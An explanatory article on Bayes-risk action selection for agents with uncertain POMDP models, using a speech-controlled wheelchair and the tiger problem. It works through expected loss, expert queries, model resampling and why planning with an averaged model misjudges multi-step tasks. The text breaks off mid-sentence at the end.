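# Bayes-risk action selection: choosing actions when the agent's model of the world is uncertain

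## Acting on an uncertain model: the background

Bayes-risk action selection is a rule for choosing actions when an agent (a robot or program that acts on its surroundings) has several candidate descriptions of its task and does not know which is true. The agent works out how much each action would lose under each description, averages those losses weighted by the probability of each description, and takes the action with the smallest average, or expected, loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) proposed the rule for machines that learn while they work with people. It added that the machine should ask an expert for the right action whenever even its best option has a large expected loss. The rule belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn how to act over many steps from rewards and penalties. Expected loss is an older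 concept from statistics.

*Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) uses the example of a robotic wheelchair whose user, or a caregiver, tells it in ordinary words where to drive. A program called the dialogue manager sits between the speech recogniser and the motors and has to work out from the recognised words what the user wants. The recogniser makes mistakes, such as outputting "coffee machine" when the user asks for the copy machine. Nobody knows beforehand how often this will happen with a new voice in a new building. It is also unclear how much a particular user will mind a trip to the wrong place, or a string of tiresome questions meant to prevent one, and users soon lose trust in a chair that misjudges these things.

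### The wheelchair as a decision problem

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the decision. For the wheelchair, it is the user's intended destination, with one extra state for before any request and another for when the request is done. The dialogue manager has no direct access to the state. It receives *observations*, which here are the keywords in the recogniser's list of best guesses. Its *actions* are to ask an open question about the destination, ask the user to confirm a particular place, drive somewhere, or do nothing.

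Two tables of probabilities connect these. The transition function T gives the chance of each next state after an action. Users seldom change their minds halfway through a request, so the state mostly stays the same until the chair delivers them. The observation function Ω gives the chance of hearing each keyword, given the state and the action just taken. The *reward* R assigns a number to each pair of state and action to express what the designer or user wants. Reaching the right place has a large positive reward, asking a question has a small penalty, and driving to the wrong place has a large penalty. The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent as much as an immediate one.

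Together these make up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Below, a *model* means a POMDP with every probability and reward specified.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a probability for each possible state, its *belief over states*, written b. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

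b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The agent first works out where the state has probably moved, then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. This belief contains all the information from the history that is relevant to the next decision. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The agent can find a good policy using the *action value*, or Q-value, which is the expected total reward, under one model, of taking an action now and then acting optimally for that model.

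Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′)

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, b′ is the belief after observing o, and V(b′) is the largest action value at b′. The equation explains why a chair might ask a question despite the penalty for asking, because the answer makes its belief more certain and so raises the expected value of driving. Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems, so practical programs compute the values at a limited set of beliefs and estimate the rest.

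All of this depends on the numbers in the tables. In one of Doshi and Roy's simulations, with five destinations, the dialogue manager started with a guessed model in which it heard the right keyword 70 percent of the time after an open question, with a penalty of 50 for driving to the wrong place and a reward of 100 for completing the task. In the simulated world, the true keyword accuracy was 50 percent and the true penalty was 500. This example assumes that all five places are equally likely at the start and that mishearings fall evenly on the other four names. The manager asks once and hears "coffee". Under the guessed model, the coffee machine now has probability 0.7, and driving there at once brings an average immediate reward of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55. Under the true model, the probability is 0.5 and the average is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200, so driving would be a bad mistake.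 Even a second "coffee" would raise the probability only to 0.8 and the average to −20.

### Chance, hidden state and unknown model

Even when every number in the model is right, results still vary because the speech recogniser sometimes makes mistakes. This variation is due to chance within a known model. Learning does not remove it, so a good policy can only allow for it.

Uncertainty about what the user wants is different from uncertainty about the model. The user wants something definite, which the agent can't observe but can learn about by asking questions. The POMDP already handles this uncertainty, because its belief over states represents it and its policy determines when another question is worth asking. The uncertainty starts over with each new request.

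Uncertainty about the model persists across dialogues. The agent may not know whether the recogniser catches the right word 70 percent of the time or 50, or whether the penalty for a wrong trip is 50 or 500. When a user confirms that the destination is the coffee machine, the agent learns the state but nothing about the penalty. It therefore needs another set of probabilities, a *belief over models*. This belief starts from the designer's rough knowledge, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. Each candidate model has its own belief over states, because the same word is stronger evidence in a model where the recogniser is more accurate.

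The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses two experiments to separate chance from model uncertainty. The first runs one policy many times in a single model, where the total reward varies between runs because of chance. The second draws many models from the belief over models and runs the policy in each often enough to get a steady average. The spread between these averages comes from uncertainty about the model. A method can guard against one kind of spread and ignore the other, which will matter for risk aversion.

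In principle a designer could finish the model before anyone uses the chair, but the model has many numbers to fill in. The model for the real wheelchair had 10 states, 21 actions and 38 observations, which requires 7,980 probabilities of hearing a keyword, 2,100 transition probabilities and 210 rewards. Many of these are easy to guess or repeat one another, but the rest need data, and data from people are hard to collect. The operator of an automated telephone service may have plenty of recorded calls, as Doshi and Roy remark, but trials with a robot take up volunteers' time. Doshi and colleagues add two further difficulties. Most learning methods identify a bad action by trying it, so the chair would have to take its user to the wrong place to learn how much the user minds. People are also poor at giving the numerical scores that such methods need after each action. The chair therefore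 has to be useful and reasonably safe while much of its model is still guesswork.

However, an agent can act sensibly without exact parameters as long as all the likely models lead to the same action, as Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) point out in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, the longer journal version of the 2008 paper. Ignorance of the model does harm only where the candidate models lead to different actions, and then only in proportion to how much worse the wrong action is. Measuring that difference requires a notion of loss.

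### Loss, and two meanings of "risk"

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the notion its modern form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In Wald's scheme there is an unknown fact about the world, θ. The statistician sees some data x and chooses an action by a decision rule δ. A loss function L(θ, a) gives the cost of action a when θ is the truth. Because the data are partly luck, Wald averaged the loss over all the data that might have turned up, holding θ fixed:

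R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(x)) | θ]

Wald called this average the *risk* of the rule (the R here has nothing to do with reward). It still depends on θ, which nobody knows. Averaging again, this time over a prior probability distribution π for θ, gives a single number, the *Bayes risk* of the rule:

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) · R(θ, δ)

An agent minimises Bayes risk by updating π on the data with Bayes' rule, then taking the action whose expected loss is smallest under the updated probabilities. In the work on wheelchairs and POMDPs, "Bayes risk" means the expected loss of one action given the agent's present belief over models. Statisticians would more often call this the posterior expected loss. Both usages lead to the same decisions, since minimising the posterior expected loss for every possible set of data also minimises the Bayes risk in the statisticians' sense.

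Wald left open what the loss should be. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed measuring it as regret, the result of the best decision one could have made knowing the facts minus the result of the decision one made. He intended it for a cautious rule that minimizes the largest possible regret and uses no probabilities. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used the same difference in a Bayesian setting and called it opportunity loss.

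Suppose a firm thinks a market is good with probability 0.6. Launching a product earns 100 in a good market and loses 80 in a bad one, while staying out earns nothing. If the firm launches, its opportunity loss is 80 with probability 0.4, or 32 on average. If it stays out, it forgoes 100 with probability 0.6, or 60 on average. So it should launch, which also gives the higher expected profit (28 against 0). If the firm knew the state of the market, it would earn 60 on average instead of 28. The difference of 32 equals the expected opportunity loss from launching, and it is the most the firm should pay to learn the truth before deciding. A learning agent makes much the same comparison when it weighs the penalty for asking an expert a question against its smallest expected loss.

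Wald used "risk" to mean an average. In economics and finance the word usually refers to the spread of the outcomes or to the worst of them, and a risk-averse person is one who would rather have 50 for certain than toss a coin for 100 or nothing. Suppose there are ten equally likely models, and one action loses 10 under every model, while another loses nothing under nine of them and 100 under the tenth. Both actions have a Bayes risk of 10, so minimising Bayes risk gives no reason to prefer either, but a risk-averse person would take the first. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn against confusing the two senses in a footnote at the start of a chapter on methods that do give weight to variance or to the worst cases.

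The distinction matters because Doshi and Roy call their criterion risk-averse and credit it with robust behaviour while the model is uncertain. In the economist's sense, that label looks doubtful, because an agent that minimises expected loss weights even a catastrophic loss only by its probability. The agent may still behave cautiously for other reasons, such as because it can ask for help or because its designer gave it a pessimistic initial belief over models. These mechanisms are separate, so evidence for one doesn't support the others.

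### Full Bayesian planning

*Full Bayesian planning* is the ideal against which to measure any shortcut. It treats the unknown parameters of the model as part of the hidden state, an idea that control theorists had by the early 1960s and called dual control. Doshi-Velez and colleagues apply it to the POMDP by combining the set of states S and the set of possible models M into a larger state space, S × M. The true model never changes, but it affects how the original state changes from step to step. The result is again a POMDP, and full Bayesian planning means finding its optimal policy.

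A full Bayesian plan takes into account what the agent will learn about the model from each action. Doshi and Roy give a case in which this would help. The chair can ask an open question or a confirming one, and the user scores each action. The agent's estimate for the confirming question is correct, but its estimate for the open question is so low that confirming wrongly looks better. An agent that relies only on its estimates will always confirm and never discover the error. A full Bayesian plan may include trying the open question despite its slightly lower expected score, provided the agent is unsure enough of its estimate and has enough dialogues ahead of it, since a good score would improve all of them.

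The plan is optimal only relative to its initial belief over models, under which no other policy has a higher expected total reward. It generally earns less than a planner who knew the true model would because, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain, it may use some actions to gather information. If the initial belief gives the true model almost no probability, the plan's optimality is of little practical use.

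Computing it is the larger problem, even in the easier case where the agent can see the state. If the agent learns the transition probabilities by counting how often each state has followed another, each step can raise any of |S| counts, where |S| is the number of states. The number of combinations of state and counts a planner must consider therefore grows roughly as |S|ᵗ over t steps. With ten states, ten steps give about ten billion combinations. If the state is hidden, the agent cannot tell which count to raise, and a single history of actions and observations is compatible with a growing number of different sets of counts. The set of possible models is also infinite, because rewards and probabilities can take any value in a continuous range. Doshi-Velez and colleagues judged that even planners that search ahead only from the current situation could not search deeply enough.

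Some small cases can be solved directly. In the one Doshi and Roy solved, the agent knew the transition and observation tables, and the user's annoyance at a wrong trip and at a wrong confirmation could each be only low or high, which left four possible models. The method does not scale, as they acknowledge, and it is hard to apply to the other parts of the model. For tasks with a visible state, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list several search methods that approach the optimal plan as computing time grows without limit. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, still describe the solutions of classical Bayesian reinforcement learning as impractical for complex tasks.

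Doshi and colleagues kept the part of the ideal that is feasible to compute. Their agent accounts for uncertainty about the hidden state when planning within each candidate model, but it chooses its next action as though that action would resolve all uncertainty about which model is true.

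## The Bayes-risk rule, step by step

A formula makes the Bayes-risk rule exact. Let p(m) be the probability that the agent gives to model m, bₘ its belief over states under that model, Qₘ the action value, and Vₘ the largest action value. The loss of action a under m is Vₘ minus Qₘ for that action, and the Bayes risk averages this loss over all models:

BR(a) = ∫ p(m) · [Vₘ(bₘ) − Qₘ(bₘ, a)] dm

The agent takes the action with the smallest BR(a). The formula has an integral instead of a sum because there are infinitely many possible models.

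Doshi-Velez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their losses are zero or negative and their agent looks for the largest one, which leads to the same decisions. Doshi's (2007) master's thesis, *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, gives an earlier version of the rule that minimises the negative losses. Taken literally, this would select the worst action, but the surrounding text makes clear that it is a mistake.

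Nobody can compute the integral, since every model in it is a POMDP that needs its own solution. The agent therefore draws a finite number of models and gives model i the weight wᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1:

BR(a) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ · [Vᵢ(bᵢ) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)]

If the agent draws N models from its belief over models, each starts with the same weight, 1/N, because more probable kinds of model are already drawn more often. For the wheelchair, Doshi and Roy found fifteen models sufficient, far fewer than the worst-case bounds require.

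### A table worked by hand

An agent might have only two candidate models, model 1 with probability 0.8 and model 2 with probability 0.2. It can act boldly, moderately or safely. For a wheelchair, these might mean driving off at once, asking the user to confirm one destination, or asking again where the user wants to go.

| Action | Value, model 1 | Value, model 2 | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 | Expected loss |
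|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 | −40 | 0 | 44 | 8.8 |
| Moderate | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 12.8 |

Under model 1 the bold action is best, and the moderate and safe actions fall short of it by 11 and 16. Under model 2 the safe action is best, and the moderate and bold actions fall short of it by 2 and 44. The expected loss is 0.2 × 44 = 8.8 for the bold action, 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.2 for the moderate one, and 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 for the safe one. The agent therefore picks the bold action, even though it does far worse than the other two under model 2.

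If the probability of model 2 rises from 0.20 to just 0.21, the moderate action has the smallest expected loss, and it remains the best choice until that probability reaches about 0.71. It is not the best action under either model, but its loss is never very large. Doshi and Roy describe the models' recommendations as votes, which doesn't fit this case because the moderate action would never win a vote. In Medusa, an earlier algorithm by Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup, the agent picks its action at random according to the models' weights, as Doshi describes it. In this example it would choose the bold action 80 percent of the time and the safe action 20 percent, with an expected loss of 9.6.

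Suppose the agent can ask an expert at a query cost ξ of 5. The rule assumes the expert's answer is the right action, which has no loss. The agent therefore asks, because the query cost is lower than the expected loss of 8.8 from acting alone. With these action values, it would ask whenever the probability of model 2 was between about 0.11 and 0.67, and act on its own otherwise.

This comparison covers only the present decision. An answer also improves later decisions by teaching the agent about the model, but the rule leaves out this benefit. An agent following the rule can therefore ask less often than a full Bayesian planner would.

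### The whole loop

1. The designer specifies an initial belief over models, and the agent draws a set of models from it.
2. The agent solves each model, which gives it the action values.
3. During a task, it keeps a separate belief over states for each model and updates all of them after every action and observation.
4. Before each step, it computes the expected loss of every action and finds the smallest.
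5. If the smallest expected loss is no greater than ξ, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the expert and does what the expert recommends.
6. After an answer, it shifts weight towards the models that agree with the expert.
7. Between tasks, or after a fixed amount of experience, it draws and solves new models that take account of everything it has observed and every answer it has received. Then it returns to step 3.

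In step 1, the designer can express rough knowledge of the probabilities as counts of imaginary observations. Seven counts for hearing "coffee" and three for hearing something else represent a guess that "coffee" has a 70 percent chance, with about as much confidence as ten real observations would justify. Counts of 70 and 30 express the same guess with much more confidence. A Dirichlet distribution turns the counts into a probability for every possible row of the table, and each new observation adds one to a count. In tests of the wheelchair's dialogue manager, Doshi gave each pair of state and action only three imaginary observations, spread over 38 keywords, so the first sampled models could differ widely.

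The designer gives ranges for the rewards. In a simulation with five destinations, Doshi let the penalty range from 20 to 1,000 for a wrong trip, from 1 to 20 for a wrong confirmation, and from 1 to 10 for an open question. The reward for the correct action was fixed at 100 and the penalty for confirming the right place at 1, which put all the models on a common scale. Multiplying all the rewards in a model by ten leaves its best actions unchanged but makes its losses ten times as large. Without a common scale, one model could dominate the average merely because its rewards were scaled up, and the query cost would have no fixed meaning.

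The agent solves the models in step 2 approximately. For the tests in the 2012 paper, Doshi-Velez and colleagues drew 50 models per problem and computed each model's values at 500 beliefs in 25 rounds of improvement. Doshi had earlier cut the time for one model from several minutes to about 0.4 seconds by updating only a small random share of the beliefs in each round. Even at that speed, fifteen new models would take six seconds, an awkward pause in a conversation. So during a task, the agent keeps the models it has and changes only their weights.

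Reweighting alone eventually fails because the best action under a model has no loss under that model. Once a single model holds nearly all the weight, the expected loss of its best action is close to zero, even if the model is wrong. With a weight of 0.99 on model 1 in the table above, the bold action has an expected loss of 0.44, so the agent does not ask. Doshi and Roy, in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, warn that a poor set of candidate models can make the dialogue manager overconfident in this way. Drawing new models restores some of the disagreement between models that the agent needs to detect its own ignorance.

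### Passive and active agents

A passive agent always takes the action with the smallest expected loss, however large that loss is, while an active agent follows the full loop and can ask the expert.

Both the passive and the active agent learn from ordinary experience. If the dialogue manager hears "printer", asks whether the user wants the printer and hears a yes, it can raise its estimate of the probability of hearing "printer" when that is the destination. But a passive agent never learns the rewards, because the user's words contain no information about them and nobody in this design gives the agent numerical scores. In the 2012 tests, the passive agent's sampled models took their rewards from the designer's initial belief throughout, while the active agent could infer something about the rewards from the expert's answers.

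Neither agent chooses an ordinary action in order to learn about the model, because each action value is calculated as if one model were certain. For example, an agent will ask the user a question to find out their destination, but never to find out how well the speech recogniser works, although it may learn this as a by-product. The active agent can deliberately learn about the model only by making a query, which it does when the expected loss is high.

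A query can take several forms. In the 2008 version, the agent proposes the action it thinks best and, if the expert says no, proposes the next best until the expert says yes. The order of the proposals gives the expert a sense of how uncertain the agent is. For the wheelchair, Doshi and Roy expressed the uncertainty in the wording of the questions. Some begin "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer", while others present the printer as only a possibility. A cautious user might agree to the first kind and refuse the second, preferring that the chair confirm the destination. Together, the two answers give the chair some information about how much the user minds mistakes.

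In the thesis, Doshi also tried hypothetical questions, such as whether a chair that is 90 percent certain of the destination should still confirm it. With four possible sets of user preferences, Doshi could choose questions whose answers would differ between the sets. That is harder when preferences can vary continuously, so the later agent asks about its current situation.

### What an answer says about the model

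The agent is uncertain about probabilities and rewards, and it has to learn about them from the action the expert names. Doshi-Velez and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise. A tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step the agent can open a door or listen, but it sometimes hears the tiger on the wrong side. It gets a large reward for opening the door without the tiger and a penalty for opening the other. In their illustration, only the size of the penalty and the probability of hearing correctly are unknown, so each possible model is a point on a plane.

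Kaelbling et al. (1998) had worked out the best policy when both numbers are known. If the agent hears correctly 85 percent of the time, it should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. If it hears correctly only 65 percent of the time, it needs a lead of five.

Suppose an agent that doesn't know how accurate its hearing is has heard the tiger twice on the left and never on the right, and asks an expert what to do. It should be 97 percent sure that the tiger is on the left if its accuracy is 85 percent, but only 78 percent sure if its accuracy is 65 percent. If the expert says to open the right-hand door, models with high accuracy become more probable, and if the expert says to listen again, models with low accuracy do. The expert's answer also depends on the penalty for opening the tiger's door, since a mild penalty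 could justify opening the right-hand door at 78 percent and a very harsh one could justify listening again at 97 percent. The answer therefore rules out some combinations of accuracy and penalty, so the two are no longer independent in the agent's belief, even if the designer started them that way. The agent can also learn that the penalty is severe without ever opening the tiger's door.

If the expert and the solver were both perfect, the agent could delete every model inconsistent with an answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues plotted which models would remain in three runs of the tiger problem, after the agent had tried opening a door 25 times in each. With two unknown numbers, the possible models formed a plane, and often only a small part of it was left. A full POMDP adds another dimension for every probability and reward, so a few answers could easily eliminate all 50 sampled models and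 leave the agent with nothing to act on. Small adjustments to the rejected models would not help much, because knowing only that a model is inconsistent does not show how to change it.

Two other measures are less strict. The first adds up the difference in value between the actions the model recommends and the actions the expert named. It varies smoothly from model to model, which would make good models easier to find, but computing it is infeasible in all but the smallest problems. The second counts how often the model disagrees with the expert. It is cruder, but the agent can compute it, and it still separates a model with one disagreement from a model with ten.

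To turn the count into a weight, Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that even a good model will sometimes disagree with the expert, because its solution is approximate or the expert has made a mistake. They set this error rate to 0.3 in their experiments. After each answer, the agent multiplies the weight of every model that agrees by 0.7 and of every model that disagrees by 0.3, then rescales the weights. (The 2012 paper uses one symbol both for this error rate and, in its update formula, for the chance of agreement. The value 0.3 only makes sense as the error rate.) One disagreement leaves a model with 43 percent of the weight it would have had with none. Five leave it with 1.4 percent, so it is nearly ruled out but can recover.

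In the two-model example, if the expert recommends the bold action, the probability of model 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. The expected loss of the bold action falls from 8.8 to about 4.3, which is less than the query cost, so the agent would now act without asking in the same situation. If the expert recommends the safe action instead, the probability of model 1 falls only to 0.63, and the moderate action has the smallest expected loss, about 7.7. The agent would need three such answers in a row before it took the safe action on its own. This calculation treats the answers as independent evidence, which gives them too much weight if the same expert has answered the same question three times.

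An expert who recommended the moderate action would contradict both models. Their weights would shrink equally and rescaling would restore them, so the agent would learn nothing about which model is better, but it would have evidence that neither is right. When all the weights fell too low, Doshi-Velez and colleagues had their agent draw new models and forced the active agent to ask the expert.

### Drawing new models

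The new models should reflect two kinds of evidence: the history h of actions and observations, and the set Ψ of the expert's answers. By Bayes' rule,

p(m | h, Ψ) ∝ p(Ψ | m) · p(h | m) · p(m)

Drawing models directly from this distribution is impractical, because whether a model is consistent with an answer depends on all its probabilities and rewards at once. *Importance sampling* draws from an easier distribution and corrects for the difference by weighting each draw. The weight is the model's probability under the distribution the agent wants, divided by its probability under the one it used. Doshi-Velez and colleagues draw from p(m | h), the belief based on the history alone. Since p(m | h) is proportional to p(h | m) · p(m), those factors cancel and the weight is p(Ψ | m). To find it, the agent solves the sampled model, replays the history that led to each past query, and checks which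 action would have been best under that model. A model that is inconsistent with k answers out of n gets a weight proportional to 0.3ᵏ · 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Drawing from p(m | h) would be easy if the agent had seen the states, because it could add each observation to the right count. It has not seen them, so it uses *forward-filtering backward-sampling* (FFBS) to draw a plausible sequence of states. *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views* (2026), which applies the method to network data, credits it to two 1994 papers, one by Carter and Kohn and one by Frühwirth-Schnatter.

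Suppose a wheelchair has two possible destinations, the coffee machine and the copy machine, which are equally likely at the start. In the current model, the recogniser catches the right word 70 percent of the time, and the user keeps the same destination from one step to the next with probability 0.95. The manager asks an open question three times and hears "copy", "coffee", "coffee".

The forward pass is the ordinary belief update. After the first word, the coffee machine has probability 0.30. After the second it has 0.52, and after the third 0.72. The backward pass starts from the end. The agent draws the last state, choosing the coffee machine with probability 0.72. If it does, it draws the state before that by multiplying the forward belief at that step by the chance of moving from each state to the one just drawn:

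P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, h) ∝ bₜ(sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This gives the coffee machine a probability of 0.95 at the second step. If the agent also draws the coffee machine at that step, its probability at the first step is 0.89. The first word was "copy", but given what followed, it was probably a mishearing.

The agent draws a whole path because the states depend on one another. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this is different from drawing each state separately from the belief at that step. Here, separate draws could easily produce a user who changes destination with every word. Drawing a path also differs from using the Viterbi algorithm, which returns only the most probable path. Using only that path would leave out the possibility that the user wanted the copy machine all along.

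Once the agent has a complete path, it can count the recogniser's hits and misses and the transitions between states. If the path is the coffee machine at all three steps, the recogniser got the right word twice and missed it once. The initial counts of 7 and 3 become 9 and 4, and the agent draws a new accuracy from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts, whose average is 69 percent. It draws new transition probabilities in the same way. Then it draws another path using the new tables, and another set of tables using the new path. After enough rounds, the tables are draws from p(m | h).

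The rewards need separate treatment because the history contains no information about them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues restrict them to a list of possible values. The agent draws each new set starting either from the designer's initial belief or from a mixture of that belief and the weighted average of the previous models' rewards. In both cases it adds a random disturbance. It uses the mixture more often when its best model agrees with more of the expert's answers. This concentrates the search where it has already succeeded. Strictly speaking, the importance weights should also correct for this preference, but the paper's formula omits that correction, so the new models may stay closer to the old rewards than the evidence warrants.

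The 2008 agent drew new models differently. It estimated the probability of each state at each step, added those probabilities to the counts, and then either replaced a model with a fresh draw or mixed the two. Doshi's thesis used a simpler test, accepting a new model only if it mispredicted no more of the expert's past answers than the worst current model did. The loop and the Bayes-risk rule are the same in each version.

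### What the method needs

The designer has to know the possible states, actions and observations in advance, and the true model must not change over time. Doshi and Roy think the first requirement is reasonable for a wheelchair, since the designer knows which requests the chair should serve and can list likely keywords. The sampled models can differ only in the numbers in their tables. If a user wants to go somewhere that is not on the list, every model is wrong in the same way, and the expected loss can be small because the models are similar, even though none of them is correct.

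The agent also needs a solver that is fast enough to run on every sampled model and accurate enough to rank the actions, because errors in the action values cause errors in the losses. Doshi and Roy say that the search for models that fit the expert's answers is the most computationally demanding part of the method. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that learning the rewards from queries alone started to become intractable in problems with more than about 26 states.

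The most demanding requirement is the expert, who is formally assumed to know the true model, have access to the same history of actions and observations as the agent, and always answer. In the simulations, the expert was a program that had solved the true model with more care than the agent could take. A wheelchair user knows their own preferences but not how often the speech recogniser makes mistakes, and Doshi concedes that a question about what the chair should do, given the conversation so far, is vague and difficult even for experienced users.

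Users also know where they want to go, which the agent does not. The method needs them to ignore this and recommend the best action given what the agent has heard. In the tiger problem, an expert who could see the tiger might tell the agent to open the right-hand door after a single sound from the left. The advice would be correct and the agent would get its reward, but the agent would infer that one sound had been enough evidence. It would therefore overestimate how well it hears or underestimate the penalty.

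## Mathematical analysis: how the rule differs from planning with an average model

Solving fifteen or fifty POMDPs to choose one action is a lot of work. In mean-model planning, the agent instead averages its candidate models into one, giving every probability and reward its expected value, and solves only that. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first published in 1999) describes nearly all earlier model-building learners as working in roughly this way. They keep one estimate of each parameter, often close to the Bayesian average, and act as though it were correct. Doshi and Roy used mean-model planning for the simpler of their two dialogue managers and gave a short derivation to show that it is sufficient. The derivation works for a single step but fails when the same unknown model governs several steps in a row.

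### Averaging values or averaging parameters

The expected loss of an action is the difference between two averages:

BR(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Vᵢ(bᵢ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)

Because the first sum does not depend on the action, minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising the average action value, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues show. In the earlier example with bold, moderate and safe actions and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average values of 8, 7.6 and 4 rank the actions in the same order as the expected losses of 8.8, 9.2 and 12.8. The first sum, 16.8, is what the agent could expect to earn if someone told it the true model before it acted. It matters only for deciding whether to ask the expert, so an agent that never asks could skip the losses and take the action with the highest average value.

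If m̄ stands for the mean model, the two methods choose as follows:

- Bayes-risk rule: the action with the largest Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)
- Mean-model planning: the action with the largest Q(b, a) under m̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ · mᵢ

The rule solves each model and then averages the results, while mean-model planning averages the models and then solves the average model. The order makes no difference when the value is a linear function of the unknown numbers. Suppose an agent can try once for a prize of 20, and its chance of success is either 1 or 0.2, with equal probability. The attempt is worth 20 under one model and 4 under the other, or 12 on average. The mean model has a success probability of 0.6, so the attempt is again worth 0.6 × 20 = 12.

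Even for a single step, the rule and planning with an average model can give different results if two unknown numbers are multiplied together and are correlated. Suppose a wrong trip has probability 0.1 and a penalty of 50 under one model, and probability 0.5 and a penalty of 500 under another, equally likely model. The expected penalties are 5 and 250, which average 127.5. The average model has a probability of 0.3 and a penalty of 275, so its expected penalty is 82.5. An expert's answers tend to create correlations like this, as in the tiger problem.

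Over several steps, Bayes-risk action selection usually differs from planning with an average model. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, point out that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards but not in the transition and observation probabilities. The value depends on products of the probabilities of successive steps, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

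### Two crossings

A robot can take a safe route worth 10 or one of two crossings. Each crossing has two steps, and the robot cannot turn back once it starts. Each step succeeds with probability 1 under model 1 and 0.2 under model 2. The models are equally likely, so each step succeeds with probability 0.6 under the mean model. The robot earns 25 on the first crossing if both steps succeed, 13 on the second if at least one succeeds, and nothing otherwise. There is no discounting.

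| Crossing | Value, model 1 | Value, model 2 | True average | Value in the mean model | Bayes-risk rule | Mean-model planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps must succeed | 25 | 1 | 13 | 9 | Crosses | Takes the safe route |
| One success is enough | 13 | 4.68 | 8.84 | 10.92 | Takes the safe route | Crosses |

On the first crossing, the chance of two successes under the mean model is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the attempt appears to be worth 9. The true chance is 1 under model 1 and 0.04 under model 2, which averages 0.52 and makes the attempt worth 13. The mean-model agent is too cautious and stays on the safe route, which yields 3 less in expected value. On the second crossing, the chance of failing twice under the mean model is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The true chance is 0 under model 1 and 0.64 under model 2, which averages 0.32. Because the mean model halves the chance of total failure,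 the agent takes a crossing it should avoid.

Both errors arise because the average model leaves out the variance of p, the unknown chance of success. The average of p² is the square of the average of p plus the variance, which here is 0.16. Leaving out the variance understates both the chance that every attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt fails. Planning with an average model can therefore make a plan look better or worse than it is, depending on the task. It undervalues plans that need a run of successes and overvalues plans that rely on a second try.

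If the robot's first step on the crossing succeeds, the probability of model 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the second step's chance of success is then 0.87. If the first step fails, model 1 is ruled out and the second step's chance of success drops to 0.2. The mean-model agent treats the two steps as independent and uses 0.6 in both cases. People make the same mistake when they count two backup systems as independent even though one fault would disable both.

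The gap grows with the length of the task. If five steps all had to succeed, the chance would be 8 percent under the mean model, while the true average would be 50 percent. The gap shrinks as the agent gathers data. An agent with three counts for success and two for failure expects a success rate of 0.6, and its true chance of two successes in a row is 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.40, against 0.36 in the mean model. With 30 counts for success and 20 for failure, the true chance is about 0.365, against still 0.36 in the mean model. Mean-model planning is therefore at its worst early on, when the agent knows little, which is the period that interested Doshi and her co-authors.

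That last calculation uses averages, but it adds the first success to the counts before computing the second step. The standard forward search that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe for tasks with a visible state does the same at every step. It weights each possible next state by its average probability and adds one to the corresponding count before looking further ahead. Averaging the parameters correctly predicts the next step, but it is a mistake to keep using the same average for all the steps after it.

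### The derivation that the mean model is sufficient

Doshi and Roy work backwards, as POMDP solvers usually do, calculating the value with n steps left from the value with n − 1 steps left. Because the model is uncertain, they add the immediate reward to the discounted future value and average the total over the possible models. The future value is a sum of products T · Ω · Vₙ₋₁, where T is the probability of the next state, Ω is the probability of the next observation, and Vₙ₋₁ is the value of continuing from there.

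They simplify this in three steps. First, they average the reward separately, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Second, they treat T and Ω as independent, because how often users change their minds is unrelated to how often the recogniser makes errors, and so replace the average of T · Ω with the product of the two averages. Third, they treat Vₙ₋₁ as a fixed number from the previous round of calculation, which needs no averaging. Only average parameters remain, so they conclude that solving the POMDP with the expected values of the parameters is sufficient.

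The last move is the faulty one, because the value of continuing also depends on the model. On the first crossing, standing halfway is worth 25 under model 1 and 5 under model 2, or 15 on average. The derivation multiplies the average chance of getting there by the average value of being there, 0.6 × 15 = 9. The correct figure is the average of the products, (1 × 25 + 0.2 × 5) / 2 = 13. In general,

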